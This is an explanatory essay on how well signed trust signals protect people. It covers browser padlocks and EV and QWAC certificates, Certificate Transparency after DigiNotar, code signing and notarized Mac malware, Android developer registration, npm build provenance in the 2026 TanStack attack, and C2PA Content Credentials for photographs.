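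P(no name | phishing) / P(no name | honest) ≈ 1 / (1 − 0.06) ≈ 1.06

A missing name therefore raises the odds of phishing by only about 6%. It is strong evidence only for a customer who remembers that the site used to show one, and the experiment suggests that few customers do.

Some of the other evidence came from marketing. Troy Hunt, a security researcher, examined a Comodo email that cited a DevOps.com report in favour of EV. In *Extended Validation Certificates are Dead*, he compared it to an oil company commissioning a study that finds fossil fuels harmless. The sellers' interests are a reason to check their figures, but EV would fail to protect people who don't look for it even if the count of phishing sites were accurate.

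### The icons disappear

Apple removed company names from Safari's address bar in 2018. Chrome and Firefox moved them into their site information panels in autumn 2019.

The padlock lasted longer. TechSpot reports that only 14% of the top million websites used HTTPS in 2013, while by 2023 more than 95% of the pages Chrome loaded on Windows did. When nearly every site has a padlock, it no longer helps people tell sites apart. The technology news site Thurrott reported that Google's announcement in May 2023 cited the 11% figure and noted that organisations including the FBI had to tell people that a padlock does not mean a website is safe. That September, Chrome replaced the padlock on desktop computers and Android phones with a "tune" icon, a neutral symbol like those that open settings in many apps.

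von Zezschwitz and colleagues had tested such an icon. It made people more wary of the shop: 53% would have continued with their order, against 74% with the padlock. But among those who had noticed that the padlock was missing, the share willing to continue jumped from 21% to 78% after they saw the information panel, which confirmed that the connection was secure. The researchers describe this as reassurance, and the shop in their survey was a legitimate one. A fraudulent shop's panel could have displayed the same message, however, so some of these people may have made the old mistake one click later.

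Google's change removed false reassurance for people who never open the panel. It also fits Thompson and colleagues' recommendation that browsers interrupt users when something looks suspicious instead of expecting them to notice whether a reassuring icon is present.

### The European Union brings the name back

European law has gone the other way. The 2014 eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic identification and signatures, created qualified website authentication certificates, or QWACs. Like an EV certificate, a QWAC links a website to a legally identified person or company. A 2024 amendment requires browsers to recognise these certificates and display the owner's identity "in a user-friendly manner". Only small companies that are new to making browsers get a temporary exemption.

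*Response to eIDAS briefing note*, a 2023 defence of the law, argues that QWACs protect consumers from identity fraud by confirming that the company behind a site is genuine, and describes them as part of Europe's effort not to depend on foreign technology companies. Helme, in *Looks like a duck, swims like a duck, QWACs like a duck*, objects that they repeat EV's basic mistake of depending on the user. Chrome's experiment supports Helme. The law lets browsers choose how to display the company name, so it may end up in an information panel. Only 0.45% of users opened Chrome's panel during the two weeks of the experiment when no company name was visible to attract a click.

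Software can also check QWACs, without anyone having to look at them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) also sets standards for certificates used outside browsers, including under the EU's law on payment services. A bank's software can check another company's certificate on every connection.

The fiercest argument was about who decides which authorities to trust. Each browser or operating system maker keeps its own list of accepted authorities. According to Educated Guesswork, an internet security blog, an authority needs approval from Mozilla, Google, Apple and Microsoft before it can serve the public web. Under the EU's system, national governments supervise the authorities that issue QWACs. The EFF, an American digital rights group, warned that if browsers had to accept these authorities, poor responses to security incidents could harm users. *EU Policies Meet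 Global Practices* (Dikshit, 2025) describes how security researchers and browser makers sent open letters against the plan, while its supporters called their arguments disinformation.

The final law lets browser makers act against particular certificates when they have substantiated concerns about a security breach. They must report what they have done. If the national supervisor investigates and leaves the certificate's status in place, it asks them to stop. In a statement attached to the European Parliament's *European Digital Identity Framework* (2024), the Commission said that the requirement to support QWACs covers only the display of identity, and that browser makers remain free to decide how to set up encrypted connections.

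A technical standard makes that separation possible. *QWAC Technical Details Emerge* (Ristić, 2025) describes two designs. In the first, a single certificate both secures the connection and names the company, so its issuer must also meet the browser makers' requirements. In the second, the website has an ordinary certificate for encryption and a separate QWAC for the name, and it uses the QWAC's key to sign a file that links the two. Under the second design, a mistake by the authority that issued the QWAC could cause a browser to display the wrong company, but could not let an attacker intercept the connection. This design requires more work from browser makers and website owners.

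The Commission adopted this standard for browsers in December 2025, and its rules apply from 6 January 2027. Mozilla's *153.0 Firefox Release* (2026), dated July 21, announced that the browser now "verifies and displays" QWACs. keeler confirms in *enable QWACs by default on desktop* that the feature does not cover Android. A comment in Mozilla's source code describes a QWAC as "essentially an EV certificate (EU's version)". According to Chromium's *VerifyQWACs*, Google's developers have written code to display QWACs in Chrome's information panel, but the code works only when a special setting is on.

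The public had shown little demand beforehand. AgID's *eIDAS QWAC Validator*, an Italian government add-on for Firefox that lights up an EU flag on sites with a QWAC, had eight users in October 2025.

### DigiNotar and the public logs

A 2011 attack on DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, had shown browser makers why they might need to drop an authority quickly. An intruder broke in that June and in July issued hundreds of false certificates, including one that worked for every Google address. Someone then used it to intercept connections between Google and people in Iran. The signatures were valid and the chain ended at an authority that browsers accepted, so most browsers displayed the padlock as usual. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, counted about 300,000 internet addresses that had probably been exposed, more than 99% of them in Iran.

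DigiNotar noticed the break-in that July and revoked the false certificates it found, but did not warn the public. The Google certificate remained in use until late August, when an Iranian Gmail user asked on a Google help forum about a warning in Chrome. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to certify Google's websites, and DigiNotar was not on it. Browser makers then removed DigiNotar from their own lists, and the company went bankrupt in September. The Dutch state had accredited DigiNotar to issue qualified certificates for electronic signatures, and the government had used it for its own websites.

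No ordinary user could have discovered the fraud by studying the padlock or the certificate. Google could have recognised the certificate as false at once, but for seven weeks it did not know the certificate existed. Engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency to expose such certificates. Authorities submit their certificates to public logs of the kind described earlier, and each log returns a signed receipt that commits its operator to publishing the entry, usually within a day. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected newly issued certificates that come without such receipts. To make a false certificate work in Chrome, an intruder at an authority like DigiNotar would therefore have to publish it or break into the logs as well.

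The user does not have to do or understand anything. The browser checks the receipts, and domain owners and researchers watch the logs. In September 2015 this monitoring exposed an EV certificate for google.com that a Symantec-owned authority had issued during a test, without a request from Google. Investigators later found more failures at Symantec, and by the end of 2018 the main browsers had stopped trusting its old certificates.

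The logs help only if someone checks them. In September 2025 the internet company Cloudflare learned that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had been issuing certificates for Cloudflare's address 1.1.1.1 without permission since February 2024. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare's monitoring had missed them. Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not accept Fina's certificates, but Microsoft's software did.

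Carroll's certificate was in the logs too. When Hardeman wrote that Comodo had revoked it "fairly promptly", Carroll replied with a link to a public record showing that at least four months had passed. But Stripe of Delaware would not have found the certificate by watching the logs for its own domains, because stripe.ian.sh belonged to Carroll. Stripe would have had to search for its company name, and someone would then have had to judge whether a second Stripe, Inc was a fraud or simply another company.

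## Signed and notarized applications

A verified publisher's name can also appear when someone installs a program. A mistake there can do more harm, because a malicious program can copy saved passwords and run again after every restart, whereas a fake shop gets only what a visitor types into it. Windows and macOS therefore check downloaded programs before opening them for the first time.

### What Windows checks

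A developer signs a program much as the laboratory signed its water report. The signature and the developer's certificate come with the file, and Windows checks both. If the check passes, it shows whose key signed the file and that the file hasn't changed since, but not what the program does.

Many signatures also include a timestamp, a second signature from a separate authority that records when the developer signed. If the developer signed a program before the certificate expired, the signature remains valid afterwards, so old software keeps working. But timestamped malware can also pass the check for years unless the certificate authority revokes the certificate.

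According to Kim, Kwon and Dumitras in *Certified Malware* (2017), Windows users see the result of a signature check when a program asks for administrator rights. The prompt shows the publisher's name or a notice that the publisher is unknown, and the user can approve the request either way.

Windows also has SmartScreen, which judges downloaded programs by the reputation of the file and of the certificate that signed it. According to Microsoft, when a new program has a valid certificate, Windows warns that it doesn't recognise the program and shows the publisher's name, until the program has built up a reputation. For an unsigned program, Windows shows the warning "Windows protected your PC", and the user has to choose "Run anyway" to open it. If no warning appears, the file or certificate has a good record with Microsoft, but this doesn't mean that anyone has studied the program's code.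 Such a record resembles the track records that Goldman recommends to novices.

Developers could once skip the wait by buying an Extended Validation certificate, the software equivalent of the certificates that put company names in browsers. *Best Practices for SmartScreen AppRep* (2024) explains that from about 2013 to 2019, every file signed with one started with a good reputation. Each certificate now has to build its own reputation.

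### What Apple checks

Apple introduced Gatekeeper, which checks downloaded Mac apps, in 2012 and added notarization in 2018, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Notarization*. A developer who distributes an app outside Apple's App Store signs it with a certificate from Apple, called a Developer ID, and uploads it to Apple. An automated service scans the app for known malware. If the scan finds none, Apple issues a signed ticket, which the developer attaches to the app. Apple's *Notarizing macOS software before distribution* says that notarization "is not App Review", the process for App Store apps. In 2019 Apple said that 99% of submissions had received an answer within 15 minutes.

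When someone first opens the app, Gatekeeper looks for the ticket in the file and online, and confirms that it matches the app. The user then sees the normal prompt to confirm opening an app from the internet, with a note that Apple checked it for malicious software and detected none.

An Apple notarization ticket proves only that Apple's scanner did not recognise the file as malware on the day the developer submitted it. The scanner may miss new malware, and it cannot examine anything the app downloads later. Apple can correct a mistake by issuing a revocation ticket, a small record containing the app's hash that causes Macs to block the app. According to Apple's *Notarization*, these records go out much more often than updates to the Mac's built-in malware scanner.

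### How malware came to carry valid signatures

Stuxnet, a sabotage program discovered in 2010, included components signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese chip companies. Kim and colleagues studied how common such signatures were in ordinary malware. They used antivirus reports from millions of computers, keeping only files that at least 20 antivirus products had flagged. They found 189 pieces of malware with correct signatures, made with 111 different certificates. The oldest dated from 2003.

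| How the attacker probably got the certificate | Certificates | Share revoked |
|---|---|---|
| Stole a real publisher's key | 72 | 15.3% |
| Posed as a real company | 22 | 40.9% |
| Set up a shell company | 5 | 80.0% |

Three more certificates belonged to developers who unknowingly signed programs that malware on their computers had infected. The researchers could not classify the other nine.

Of the eight publishers who replied to Kim and colleagues, five had not known that someone was misusing their stolen certificates. One said that all of its developers had access to the computers where it kept its keys. Criminals could also pose as companies that made no software, such as a Korean delivery firm, which had no reason to watch for a software certificate in its name. Website owners can search public logs for false certificates, but software publishers had no such log, so the team suggested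 creating one.

Authorities had revoked only 27 of the 111 certificates. The team estimated that 80% of abused certificates stay usable for more than 5.6 years after they first sign malware. Revocation can also fail if the authority chooses the wrong date from which signatures stop counting. A date that is too early invalidates legitimate programs, as happened to some signed with one of the certificates used for Stuxnet. If the date is too late, the malware remains valid, as happened with seven of the certificates. Kim, Kwon and colleagues later found in *The Broken Shield* that some revocations also failed to reach users' computers.

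Some attackers had no signing key and copied a signature from a legitimate program onto their malware. The copied signature fails the check because the hash doesn't match, and Windows treated such files as unsigned. To test antivirus products, the team copied two expired certificates and their signatures onto five pieces of ransomware, producing ten files. Each of 34 products missed at least one of these files despite having caught the same ransomware when it was unsigned. The researchers think the products scanned signed files less thoroughly to save time, and that many did not check the signature properly. If so, experts had built products that took the presence of a signature as reassurance, a mistake one might expect from a layperson.

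The problem has since grown. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified 11,797 certificates from recognised authorities that had signed malware. The authorities had revoked 17.56% of them, but this rate is not strictly comparable with Kim and colleagues' because the newer study used a looser definition of malware. More than 91,000 malicious files still passed Microsoft's verification tool. Windows shows users the same notice for these files as for legitimate software.

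### Notarized malware on the Mac

In December 2025 the security company Jamf described malware that had passed Apple's scan as well. *From ClickFix to code signed* (Xhaflaire, 2025) examines a new version of MacSync Stealer, which steals data from Macs. Earlier versions had to persuade victims to paste a command into Terminal, the Mac's command-line program, or drag a file there. The new version came inside an installer for a supposed messaging app. The installer was signed with a Developer ID and notarized, so the victim only had to open it.

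The app worked in four steps.

1. It checked for an internet connection and quit if there was none, which Xhaflaire interprets as an attempt to avoid running in test environments.
2. It downloaded a script from the attackers' server.
3. It removed the quarantine mark, a label on downloaded files that prompts Gatekeeper to check them, and ran the script.
4. It deleted the script.

The app that Apple notarized did not contain the script that did the stealing. The app itself may have contained no known malware, in which case Apple's ticket was correct.

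A notarized app should bring up only the normal first-launch prompt, which includes a sentence about Apple's check. The installer still told victims to right-click the app and choose "Open", a familiar way to get an app past Gatekeeper, though this app didn't need it. When Jamf analysed the samples, only one antivirus engine detected some of them, and Apple had revoked none. Jamf reported the developer account, and Apple then revoked its certificate.

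Jamf found the same pattern again in July 2026. *CrashStealer* (Xhaflaire, 2026) describes a signed and notarized installer called Werkbit Setup, which passed Gatekeeper and downloaded malware disguised as Apple's crash reporter. The malware displayed a fake macOS password prompt, tested each password and kept asking until it got the right one. It then searched for about 80 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet and 14 password managers. The attackers' website released the installer only to visitors who entered a meeting PIN, which probably kept many security researchers from getting it. The Developer ID was in an individual's name, which helps to trace an attacker only if the name is the attacker's own. Jamf reported this account to Apple too.

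In April 2026 The Eclectic Light Company warned that fraudulent Mac apps are "commonly notarised". In August it reported that Apple had updated XProtect, the malware scanner built into macOS, to detect malware by its behaviour on some Macs. This kind of detection could catch an app that turns harmful only after Apple has scanned it.

It is harder to establish how much these prompts influence people. Kim and colleagues suggest that users may feel encouraged to install a program if Windows describes its publisher as verified, but they did not test this. In Chrome's experiment, hiding verified company names hardly changed what people did on websites. An installation prompt may have more influence because it interrupts people and requires a decision, whereas those names only appeared beside the address. That influence may fade as people get used to the prompt, as happened with certificate warnings.

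### What signing achieves if nobody reads the name

The best defence of signing doesn't depend on users. A signature ties a program to a publisher who has something to lose. Haber (2012), in *Microsoft SmartScreen & Extended Validation (EV) Code Signing Certificates*, warned developers that distributing malicious code would cost them the reputation of both the file and the certificate. An attacker who loses a certificate has to get another one, so the attack pays only if

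v × n × t > c

where v is the profit per victim, n is the number of new victims a day, t is the number of days before the certificate stops being useful, and c is the cost of getting it. Suppose an attacker makes $2 from each of 50 victims a day and pays $1,000 for a certificate. If the authority revokes it after a week, the attacker has made $700 and loses money. After 51 days the attacker has made $5,100.

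On Windows, t is often long. Zhao and colleagues found that an average of 51 days passed between the signing of malware and its first detection on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, and that most of the certificates in their data were never revoked. And c is not always high enough to stop criminals. Attackers can buy signing certificates instead of stealing keys themselves, and *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Gates and colleagues, 2018) studied four leading sellers on an underground market for them. Zhao and colleagues found no significant relationship between the price an authority charged and how many of its certificates criminals abused. Some attackers also collected several certificates under slightly different names so they could continue after losing one.

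Apple is better placed to keep t short because it issues the certificates and tickets and makes the operating system. Once Jamf reported MacSync, Apple could act for every Mac user, most of whom had never heard of a Developer ID. But someone had to find the malware first, and revocation cannot recover passwords that have already been stolen.

Counts of signed malware also leave out the attackers whom signing defeated. In the antivirus data that Kim and colleagues used, only about 1 in 67 detected files had a signature at all. In 2012, by contrast, Microsoft reported that more than 83% of downloads had one, up from 73% before SmartScreen began to score reputations. If these figures roughly describe malicious and honest programs, then

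P(unsigned | malicious) / P(unsigned | honest) ≈ 0.985 / 0.17 ≈ 6

The two figures come from different sets of files, so the result is only a rough guide to that period. But a missing signature on a program was much better evidence of danger than a missing company name on a website, so Microsoft had good reason to make Windows stricter about unsigned programs.

### The cost to honest developers

By the same figures, up to 17% of downloads had no signature, and many of those programs must have been harmless. Their developers could buy a certificate, but that does not end the warnings at once. In *Microsoft SmartScreen and OV Certificates*, a thread on a forum for users of the programming tool Xojo, one developer complained that apps signed with a new certificate still set off SmartScreen after more than seven weeks. Another said the warnings had stopped only after seven months. One poster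 called a standard certificate "the new unsigned app, but expensive". A few complaints don't show how common such delays are, but by Microsoft's own description, a valid signature is not enough to prevent warnings at first.

A reputation system has no record of new developers, honest or criminal, so it warns users about both. Someone who steals an established publisher's key may inherit its good reputation, and an honest developer who replaces an old certificate may have to rebuild theirs.

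To sell a harmless program, small developers may also have to explain to customers how to bypass the warnings. Customers who have done this several times will find nothing odd about a malicious installer that comes with instructions to right-click and choose "Open".

### Android's register of developers

Google is now extending identity checks to nearly all Android developers. Android apps already carried signatures, but developers could create the signing key without telling anyone their name. *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* (Frey, 2025) announced in August 2025 that developers would have to verify their identity and register their apps, including sideloaded apps (those installed from outside an app store). Frey compared this to an airport ID check, which is separate from bag screening. Google confirms who the developer is but does not review the app's content.

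The aim is to stop criminals from returning under a new name after Google removes one of their apps. In support, Frey cited Google's finding that sideloaded internet sources had over 50 times more malware than Google Play. This comparison doesn't show how much an identity check would achieve by itself, because Google also reviews the apps on Google Play.

Android's developer verification rules took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on September 30, 2026, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*. At first they cover only seven app stores, including Google's and Samsung's. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, reports that Google will start extending them to all countries in January 2027 and to every source of apps over the following months. Google says registered apps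 already account for more than 99% of installations, but the rest could include many apps with few users.

Google lets students and hobbyists share apps with a limited number of devices without paying a fee or showing government ID. *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) gave the limit as 20 devices, and Google has since raised it to 50.

Users can still install unregistered apps, but they must first complete several steps, which Simons (2026) lists in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*. The user turns on a setting in the developer options, unlocks the phone again, confirms that nobody is pressuring them, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours before giving final approval. Forsythe explains that these steps are meant to resist scams in which someone coerces the user. A victim with a caller on the line can probably judge whether they are under pressure,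 even if they don't know what a signature is, and the delay gives them time to ask someone they trust.

Because Google keeps the only register, criminals cannot look for a more lenient authority, as Zhao and colleagues found them doing on Windows. They can still try to register with a stolen identity. But an honest developer whom Google rejects has no other registrar to go to.

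## Malicious software with valid provenance: TanStack, May 2026

A publisher's signature on an app doesn't show how the app was made. Most apps contain packages, which are pieces of code that other people wrote and developers download from public registries. Malicious code in a popular package can end up in many apps, and their publishers may then sign them in good faith.

npm, the registry for the JavaScript programming language, is the largest of these. GitHub, the code-hosting company that runs npm, reports that developers publish more than 30,000 packages there every day, and that hundreds of them contain malicious code. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of well-known packages with valid signed records of where they came from. Programmers and security specialists, not the general public, read such records, but some of the specialists misread these.

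### What build provenance records

Anyone can inspect the source code of an open-source package, but developers install a file that someone built from that code. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) explains that maintainers, the people who look after a package, can build this file on any computer and upload it to the npm registry, which then has no authoritative record of how they built it. A thief with a maintainer's password could upload a file that does not match the public code.

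Build provenance is meant to fill this gap. It is a signed statement of which source code a package came from and which process built it. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) compared it to the ownership history that an art historian compiles for a painting. Such a history can show that the painting came from the artist's studio, but not whether it is good.

On npm, the process has five steps.

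1. The maintainers keep their code in a repository on a site such as GitHub, along with a workflow, a file of instructions for testing, building and publishing the package.
2. The site's computers run the workflow and give it a temporary pass that names the repository and the workflow.
3. The workflow presents the pass to Sigstore, a public signing service, which checks it and issues a short-lived certificate containing the same names.
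4. The workflow signs the provenance statement, and Sigstore records the certificate in a transparency log.
5. npm publishes the statement with the package.

Maintainers therefore have no long-lived signing key to protect, unlike the Windows publishers whose stolen keys were used to sign malware. The package's npm page links to the source code and build instructions. According to GitHub's *npm provenance general availability* (2023), npm also checks that the linked code still exists and displays an error if it doesn't.

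npm's documentation warns that provenance "does not guarantee the package has no malicious code". Not everyone was so careful. When Google's Open Source Insights site began to display npm provenance, Martin-Jones, in *Introducing npm package SLSA provenance support*, wrote that users could now ensure that "malicious parties have not created, tampered with or replaced the code".

The strength of provenance as evidence depends on the service that built the software. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification that ranks build services for this purpose, and its contributors include engineers at Google and GitHub. Its *Build* page defines four levels.

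| Build level | Requirement | Protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the publisher built the package | Mistakes |
| 2 | A hosted build service that signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A build service that also isolates builds from one another and from the signing key | Tampering during the build |

At Level 2, forging a record takes a deliberate attack, "though this may be easy to perform".

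### Six minutes in May

TanStack is a family of open-source tools for building websites. On May 11, 2026, between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, according to the project's advisory, reproduced in the OSV vulnerability database as *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026). One of the packages has more than 12.7 million weekly downloads. The malware stole passwords and access keys from anyone who installed it, then used them to publish infected versions of the victim's own packages. By the end of the day, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages.

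SLSA's analysis traces the incident to an automated check that ran an outsider's proposed code with too many privileges. That code altered files in storage that the project's other jobs shared. When the release workflow next ran, it loaded the altered files, and malicious code in them took the workflow's temporary pass and used it to publish. The attackers did not steal a maintainer's password or edit the release workflow.

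The resulting attestations named the correct repository, workflow and branch, and SLSA describes them as indistinguishable from those on legitimate packages. A cautious developer who followed the links from npm would have reached TanStack's real source code. The signature was valid and the statement was true, but neither showed whether TanStack's maintainers had meant to release this code, which is what developers wanted to know.

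InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* reports that outside researchers found the malware within about 20 minutes, while TanStack's own monitoring missed it. TanStack admitted the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer if the malware had not accidentally broken the project's tests.

On May 16, Grafana Labs, a software company affected by the attack, received a ransom demand from someone threatening to release its code, and decided not to pay. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the intruders had reached only its GitHub environment, not its customers' production systems.

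### The wrong level

Unit 42 called this the first documented worm, or self-spreading malware, to publish npm packages with "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance". Several other reports also said Level 3. SLSA's analysis confirms that the signatures were valid but corrects the level, because npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2.

At Level 3, a build must not be able to plant files in storage that another build uses, reach the service's signing secrets, or influence the environment of a later build. The TanStack attack did all three, and Level 2 doesn't guarantee protection against any of them.

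The correct level had been public since 2023, when SLSA's *Bringing Improved Supply Chain Security to the Node.js Ecosystem* described npm's new provenance as Level 2 and announced a separate builder for maintainers who wanted Level 3.

The attack is a good argument for moving to Level 3, but a company that believed the mistaken Level 3 reports might conclude that the strongest available protection had failed and decide not to pay for it.

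Unit 42 correctly explained in its report that provenance confirms which process built a package, not whether that process was clean. But getting the level right also requires knowing which requirements the named build service meets. A handful of mistaken reports can't show how common such errors are among specialists, and no experiment comparable to the padlock surveys has tested it. Still, these writers had far more training than the people who thought a padlock meant a safe website, and they too thought a valid signature guaranteed more than it did.

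### Evidence and policy

SLSA's analysis separates evidence from policy. An attestation is evidence of what happened, and a policy is the rule a user applies to that evidence to decide whether what happened was good enough.

The loosest policy accepts any package with a valid attestation, so an attacker can satisfy it by building malware in their own repository. A stricter policy also requires the attestation to match the repository, workflow and build service that the user expects, but TanStack's malicious packages would have passed that check too. A policy requiring Level 3 would have blocked them, along with every legitimate TanStack release from the same build service.

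An incident at the software company Red Hat three weeks later shows why even Level 3 may not be enough. On June 1, 2026, Red Hat disclosed that attackers had put malicious code into packages for one of its web interfaces. *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) reports that the attackers took over a GitHub account through a malicious code editor add-on and used the account to change the source code. Red Hat identified 32 compromised packages, found none in its released products and closed the incident on June 17.

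These packages also had valid provenance. Unit 42 points out that the provenance was accurate, since Red Hat's own process had built them. An isolated builder would not have helped, because it would also have built a malicious package from the malicious source code.

Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave* quotes the security company Wiz as saying that the malicious changes bypassed code review. The latest version of SLSA's specification includes a separate Source Track, which records who made a change and whether the project's review rules were followed. A user whose policy required proof of review could have refused the Red Hat packages, but would probably still have accepted TanStack's, because the attackers had not changed that project's source code.

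### Whom each remedy asks users to trust

SLSA recommends several remedies, but each one shifts trust to someone else, and SLSA acknowledges that "the trust root moves rather than disappears". With an isolated, Level 3 builder, the user relies on the build platform, whereas at Level 2 the user has to trust every developer who can influence the build, since any of them could compromise it. The builder that SLSA announced in 2023 builds and signs on separate virtual machines, so that malicious code in the build can't reach the signing key, but maintainers who use it hand the work to a shared workflow that other people control.

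Independent rebuilding relies less on the original platform. Someone else builds the package from the same source code on separate computers and compares the result with the published file. If the files match, it is very unlikely that anyone tampered with the published one during or after the build, unless the same attacker compromised both builders. The user still has to trust the rebuilder. They also have to trust the source code, so rebuilding would not have exposed the Red Hat malware.

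A mismatch is much harder to interpret. Solarin and colleagues used software to try to rebuild 34,005 packages from npm and three other registries automatically from public information. Between 53% and 87% of completed rebuilds matched, depending on the registry, ignoring differences that don't affect how the program runs, such as documentation. Many mismatches arose because the project had not recorded which versions of its tools it used. The most common obstacle was identifying the exact version of the source code a package came from, even though the team had already excluded packages with no public repository.

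Suppose that attackers have tampered with 1 package in 10,000, that every such package fails to match, and that 13% of honest packages fail too, as on the best of the four registries. Then

P(tampering | mismatch) ≈ 1 / (1 + 1,300) ≈ 0.08%

An installer that warned users about every mismatch would raise as many false alarms as the old certificate warnings. Rebuilding is more useful to a specialist who can examine the differences, or to a user who installs the rebuilder's copy instead of the original. In the TanStack case, SLSA expects that a clean rebuild would have differed from the poisoned packages.

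Few organisations can check all the evidence for every package they use. SLSA's *Verification summary* describes how they can delegate the work to a verifier, which examines the attestations, applies a policy and signs a single statement of the result. Users who trust the verifier don't need to see the evidence, which also lets a software company keep details of its suppliers or build process private. This is the most convenient remedy for a layperson, but also the one most like the green tick on the water report. A verifier that checked only the expected repository and workflow would have signed an approval of TanStack's malicious packages.

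SLSA also suggests an alert whenever a package is published from a workflow run that ended in failure. Both of the runs that published TanStack's malware had failed, but the usual tools for checking provenance don't check whether the run failed. SLSA estimates that an alert could have come within minutes and shortened the exposure by hours. Outsiders noticed the malware in about 20 minutes without one, but TanStack's advisory, first published nearly five hours after the attack, still described the removal as under way. An alert helps only if someone sees it and acts. This one would also have depended on the attackers' mistake of breaking the tests, and an attacker who left them intact would not set it off.

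In June 2026, GitHub closed part of the route that TanStack's attackers had used by stopping less trusted workflows from altering storage they share with other workflows. In May, it had also introduced staged publishing, which holds back a new release until a maintainer approves it with a second form of identification. The maintainer should know whether a release is due, but maintainers have to turn the feature on, and users have to trust them not to approve releases out of habit.

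On August 4, a worm called ChainDrop spread by another route, the account of a maintainer of the keyv packages. According to Zscaler's *Tracking Shai-Hulud*, the attacker changed the source code, and the project's own release process then published it. Some of the worm's releases had valid provenance, which Harness, a company that sells software-delivery tools, called "not technically false".

### Impostors and stolen passwords

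Provenance still works well against impostor packages. Many package managers, the tools that install packages, identify a package only by its name, according to SLSA's summary of two common attacks. In typosquatting, an attacker publishes malware under a slight misspelling of a popular package's name. In dependency confusion, the attacker publishes a fake package under the same name as a company's private one, so that the company's computers fetch the fake instead.

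An impostor can't obtain provenance that names the real project's repository, because Sigstore takes the name from a pass that only the project's own workflows receive. Software can therefore reject the fake, but only if it checks which repository the provenance names. The impostor can still get valid provenance for their own repository, just as a phisher can get a padlock for a lookalike address.

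Users also can't distrust every package that lacks provenance, because Solarin and colleagues found attestations for only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. A missing attestation is therefore about as weak a warning as a missing company name in a browser. It is more suspicious if the same package used to have one, as might happen when a thief uses a stolen password to upload a file. Few people remembered which websites used to display a company name, but software can check whether earlier versions of a package had provenance.

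The package manager pnpm has offered such a check since November 2025. If users turn it on, it refuses any release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, tested it on the latest versions of the 1,000 most popular npm packages and found that 16 would not install. Fourteen of these failures were caused by one release, a security fix for the package semver that lacked provenance because someone had published it by hand. Of 4,516 public repositories that had turned the check on, 994 had made an exception for that release. The check blocked 7.6% of recently updated packages.

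The check also misses most attacks. Santos-Grueiro examined npm's malware advisories since April 2023 and found that only 17.5% of the attacked packages had any earlier evidence to compare. In a closer study of 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, pnpm flagged 17 releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of them past the check by adding evidence themselves. The study excludes attacks like the one on TanStack, in which the attacker controls the project's own workflow, because those releases come with the usual evidence.

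Waiting to install new releases did better. Santos-Grueiro calculates that a strict rule against installing anything less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases in those 12 attacks. GitHub's automatic update tool, Dependabot, has waited three days by default since July 2026, except for security fixes. Users can follow such a rule without understanding signatures, but it protects them only if someone else examines new releases in the meantime.

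## Content Credentials for photographs and video

Content Credentials are signed records for photographs, video and audio, similar to build provenance but intended for the general public rather than programmers. The standard behind them comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. A credential can show which camera took a picture, how it was edited and whether an AI system made it.

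Supporters hope that credentials will expose fakes and protect genuine pictures from people who call them fake. In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) recalls that the human rights group WITNESS began building tools for trustworthy filming about fifteen years ago, after a wave of claims that real footage from places such as Syria was false. In September 2026 Apple announced that the iPhone 18 Pro would be able to sign photographs as it takes them.

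### One photograph, from camera to screen

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports C2PA. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the first consumer camera to support it was Leica's M11-P, in October 2023.

The camera hashes the image and writes a manifest, a set of statements about the file that includes the hash and might also give the camera model, the time and the place. The camera signs the manifest with a private key and adds the certificate for that key to the file. Because a camera's clock may be wrong, an outside service can also add a timestamp, as with signed programs.

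At the office, an editor crops the picture and brightens it. If the editing program supports C2PA, it records these changes in a second manifest and signs the manifest with its own key. The file then contains a chain of records that leads back to the camera. A program that doesn't support C2PA leaves a gap in the chain.

The newspaper uploads the picture, and its website makes smaller copies for phones. Resizing changes the file, so the hash in the manifest no longer matches unless the website's software signs a new manifest. Many systems drop the manifest instead.

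If the manifest survives, an app can check its hash, signature and certificate for the reader. C2PA (2025) describes separate lists of trusted authorities for signers and time-stamping services. The app then displays the result, usually behind an icon or a menu. In Google Messages on Android, for example, users press and hold a picture, tap "Info" and look for "How this was made" (Sood, 2026, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*).

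The newspaper's reader could learn from this that a certain camera took the picture and that someone later cropped and brightened it. But the caption might name the wrong street, or the picture might show the only deep puddle in town. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that checking a signature can't reveal events that nobody recorded or establish that the scene itself is true.

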